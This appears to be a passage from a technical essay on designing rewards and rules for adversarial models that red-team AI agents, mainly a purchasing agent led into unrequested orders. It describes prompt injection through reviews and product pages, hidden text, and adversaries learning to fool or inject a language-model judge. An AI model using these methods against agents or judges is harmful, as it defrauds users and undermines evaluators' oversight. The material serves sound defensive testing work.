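The fourth and fifth attempts violate their rules completely, so v is 1 and they score −2 and −5. If v for the length limit is the excess as a share of the limit, capped at 1, a text of 550 characters scores −3.1 and one of 5,000 characters scores −4. The adversary can then raise its score by shortening its text, whereas the original reward gives both texts −3. The ranking stays the same, because the smallest violation of one rule still scores below the worst violation of the next.

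Training can still favour an adversary that occasionally breaks a rule, as in the driving tests, so testers should discard invalid attempts before calculating a success rate.

### Penalties or zero for invalid attacks

GPT-Red gets 0 for an invalid attack, the same as for a valid attack that fails. This is simpler than a ranked penalty, and it works as long as no valid attempt can score below 0. It fails if a tester combines it with graded margins. In the table, the second and third attempts would keep their −0.5 and −1, while the two that broke rules would get 0, so an adversary that rarely succeeded would learn to break rules.

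A reward of 0 also gives the adversary no information about the rules until one of its texts succeeds. Suppose an adversary trained with group relative policy optimization writes eight texts that all fail, one of which also edits a forbidden page. If every text gets 0, every advantage is 0 and the adversary learns nothing. With the revised reward, seven texts might get −1 and the eighth −5. The seven then have advantages of about 0.38 and the eighth about −2.65, so training makes the forbidden edit less likely.

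The size of the penalty makes no difference in that group because it has only two different scores. The algorithm divides by the standard deviation, so a penalty of −2 would produce the same advantages as −5. The ranking still decides which texts become more likely.

Penalties also have a drawback. In the same group, training makes the seven harmless texts more likely, even though none of them worked. An adversary trained on many such groups could learn to obey every rule by writing something innocuous. Zero is probably better for a capable model that can follow written rules from the start. A ranked penalty is more useful for an adversary that breaks rules often and rarely succeeds.

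### What a yes-or-no score leaves out

A score that records only whether the attack worked is the same for an agent that emptied its basket at the last moment and one that ignored the page completely. An adversary facing a robust agent needs this difference to start learning, because its early attacks rarely succeed. The score is also the same for a £5 order and a £1,000 order, so the adversary has no reason to look for the more serious failure.

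But graded scores can also favour texts that never make the agent fail. Suppose one text always gets toner into the basket but never gets the agent to buy it, for an average score of −0.5. Another leads to a £300 order in 30% of attempts, scoring 0.3, and has no effect in the rest, scoring −1. Its average is 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.61, so training would favour the first text. An extra reward of 1 for any real order raises the second average to −0.31, and training would then favour the second text. Adaptive stress testing gives a fixed bonus for a failure for the same purpose.

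Graded scores are therefore best used only for training. In a test report, the share of cases with an unrequested order is easier to interpret than an average margin. The report can also include the cost of those orders.

### Errors by the judge

No simple program can decide whether a page is plausible, so testers will probably use a language model as the judge. Even an accurate judge can let through enough implausible pages to distort the results. Suppose the adversary writes 500 plausible and 500 implausible pages, and the judge classifies 95% of each correctly. Suppose also that the implausible pages, which can give orders openly, work 60% of the time, and the plausible ones 2% of the time. The judge would let through 25 implausible pages, about 15 of which would work, and 475 plausible pages, about 10 of which would work, so most of the successful attacks would come from implausible pages.

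| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Texts written | 500 | 500 |
| Accepted by the judge | 475 | 25 |
| Accepted and successful | 9.5 | 15 |

About 61% of the recorded successes come from pages that should not have counted.

Training makes this worse because it rewards the adversary for texts that the judge wrongly accepts. If the judge tends to accept anything that reads like a legal notice, the adversary may learn to present every order as one. The judge's error rate on these texts could then be far above the 5% that testers measured before training. Exploiting the judge's errors adds to the many ways of cheating that Wallace and colleagues warn about, in which an attacker edits material that a realistic adversary could not reach.

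The judge is also a language model that reads text written by an attacker, so it is vulnerable to prompt injection. For example, an attacker might write in a note that the supplier's legal department has approved the wording. This claim is of no use to the agent, but it may persuade the judge.

Testers can limit the damage by leaving as little as possible to the judge. A program can check that the page keeps its layout, prices and links, and can reject invisible characters. A second judge, not used in training, can then review the successful attacks. If the training judge accepts 95% of them and the second judge only 40%, the adversary may have learned to fool the training judge. The second judge might just be stricter, so testers should also compare how often each judge accepts ordinary supplier notes.

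People should also check a sample of the successful attacks. If 20 of 50 are implausible, a reported success rate of 30% falls to about 18%, with a wide margin of error. They should check rejected attacks too, because a judge that wrongly rejects plausible attacks makes the agent look safer than it is.

### How strict the rules should be

Tight rules can exclude attacks that real opponents would use. A requirement to play sensible-looking moves would have ruled out the cyclic attack on KataGo, which human players now use. Requiring plausibility is just as doubtful for many attacks on AI agents. In the public contest on prompt injection, the most successful strategy imitated a model's private reasoning, which no honest supplier would put on a product page. An attacker can also hide text from human visitors, as Zenity did when it attacked the Atlas browser. The fourth rule for the purchasing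 agent makes sense if a person or a filter reviews the page before the agent reads it. If nobody does, the rule makes the agent look safer in testing without protecting it from attackers.

Loose rules for the adversary produce failures that nobody needs to fix, and training on those failures can do harm. Chen and colleagues trained driving programs in ordinary traffic, against the unconstrained adversary, and against FREA, then measured how often each program crashed.

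| Program trained in or against | Ordinary traffic, Town05 | FREA, Town05 | Ordinary traffic, Town02 | FREA, Town02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 11% | 39% | 39% | 79% |
| Unconstrained adversary | 17% | 36% | 40% | 79% |
| FREA | 3% | 31% | 40% | 73% |

In Town05, the program trained against the unconstrained adversary crashed more often in ordinary traffic than the one trained without an adversary. Chen and colleagues explain that a car can't learn to avoid a crash when nothing it does would help. In Town02, the type of training made almost no difference in ordinary traffic, so the evidence is mixed. The program trained against FREA also had the advantage of facing a familiar opponent in two of the four columns.

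How strict the rules should be depends on the purpose of the test. A team with limited time for repairs should start with tight rules, because the failures it finds will be hard to dismiss. A team that wants evidence of safety should prefer loose rules, because they allow every attack that tight rules allow. An agent that withstood every attack under loose rules would therefore also withstand every attack under tight ones, whereas an agent tested only under tight rules might still fail under loose ones.

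### Testing at several levels of access

Testers can use more than one set of rules. For the purchasing agent, they could describe three attackers and train an adversary for each.

| Attacker | What it may edit | What it can use to prepare | Must the text look plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | One review of up to 500 characters | The public page | Yes, because the supplier moderates reviews |
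| Dishonest supplier | All of its own product page, including reviews | Its own copy of the purchasing agent | Only where human buyers would see it |
| Intruder in the supplier's systems | All the supplier's pages and everything they send to the agent | A copy of the agent and records of its earlier visits | No |

All three attackers must follow the rule that it must remain possible to buy the paper. Each attacker's limits now come from its position, so people can argue about them in concrete terms. For example, a tester who thinks 500 characters is too few can look up the supplier's actual length limit for reviews.

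It also helps to specify what an attacker may edit separately from what it can learn, because the two are often confused. GPT-Red, for example, can edit little but learns a great deal about its target, so its results may represent an insider's attacks better than an outsider's.

The right repair depends on how much access the attack requires. If customers can trigger unrequested orders by writing a review, almost anyone can carry out the attack, and the agent should not be deployed until the flaw is fixed. If only an intruder can trigger them, better security at the supplier may help more than training the model further. A program that blocks every order the user didn't request would help against all three attackers, as long as they can't alter the request.

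Comparing success rates across levels can also reveal a weak adversary. Each attacker can do everything the previous one can, so the highest achievable success rate cannot fall from one level to the next. Suppose the measured rates are 4% for the customer, 30% for the supplier and 22% for the intruder. Unless the drop is due to sampling error, 22% understates what the intruder could achieve, because the intruder could use the supplier's attacks. The testers should run the supplier's adversary at the intruder's level and continue training it from there.

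Testers can also start with loose rules and tighten them during training. An adversary that never succeeds as a customer could first train with a supplier's freedom, then continue as the testers reduce how much text it may write and how large a region it may edit. This is like Yin and colleagues' move from weak targets to strong ones, except that the target stays the same and the rules change. It could fail for a similar reason. If the adversary's early success depends on long texts, it may have learned no attack that fits into 500 characters.
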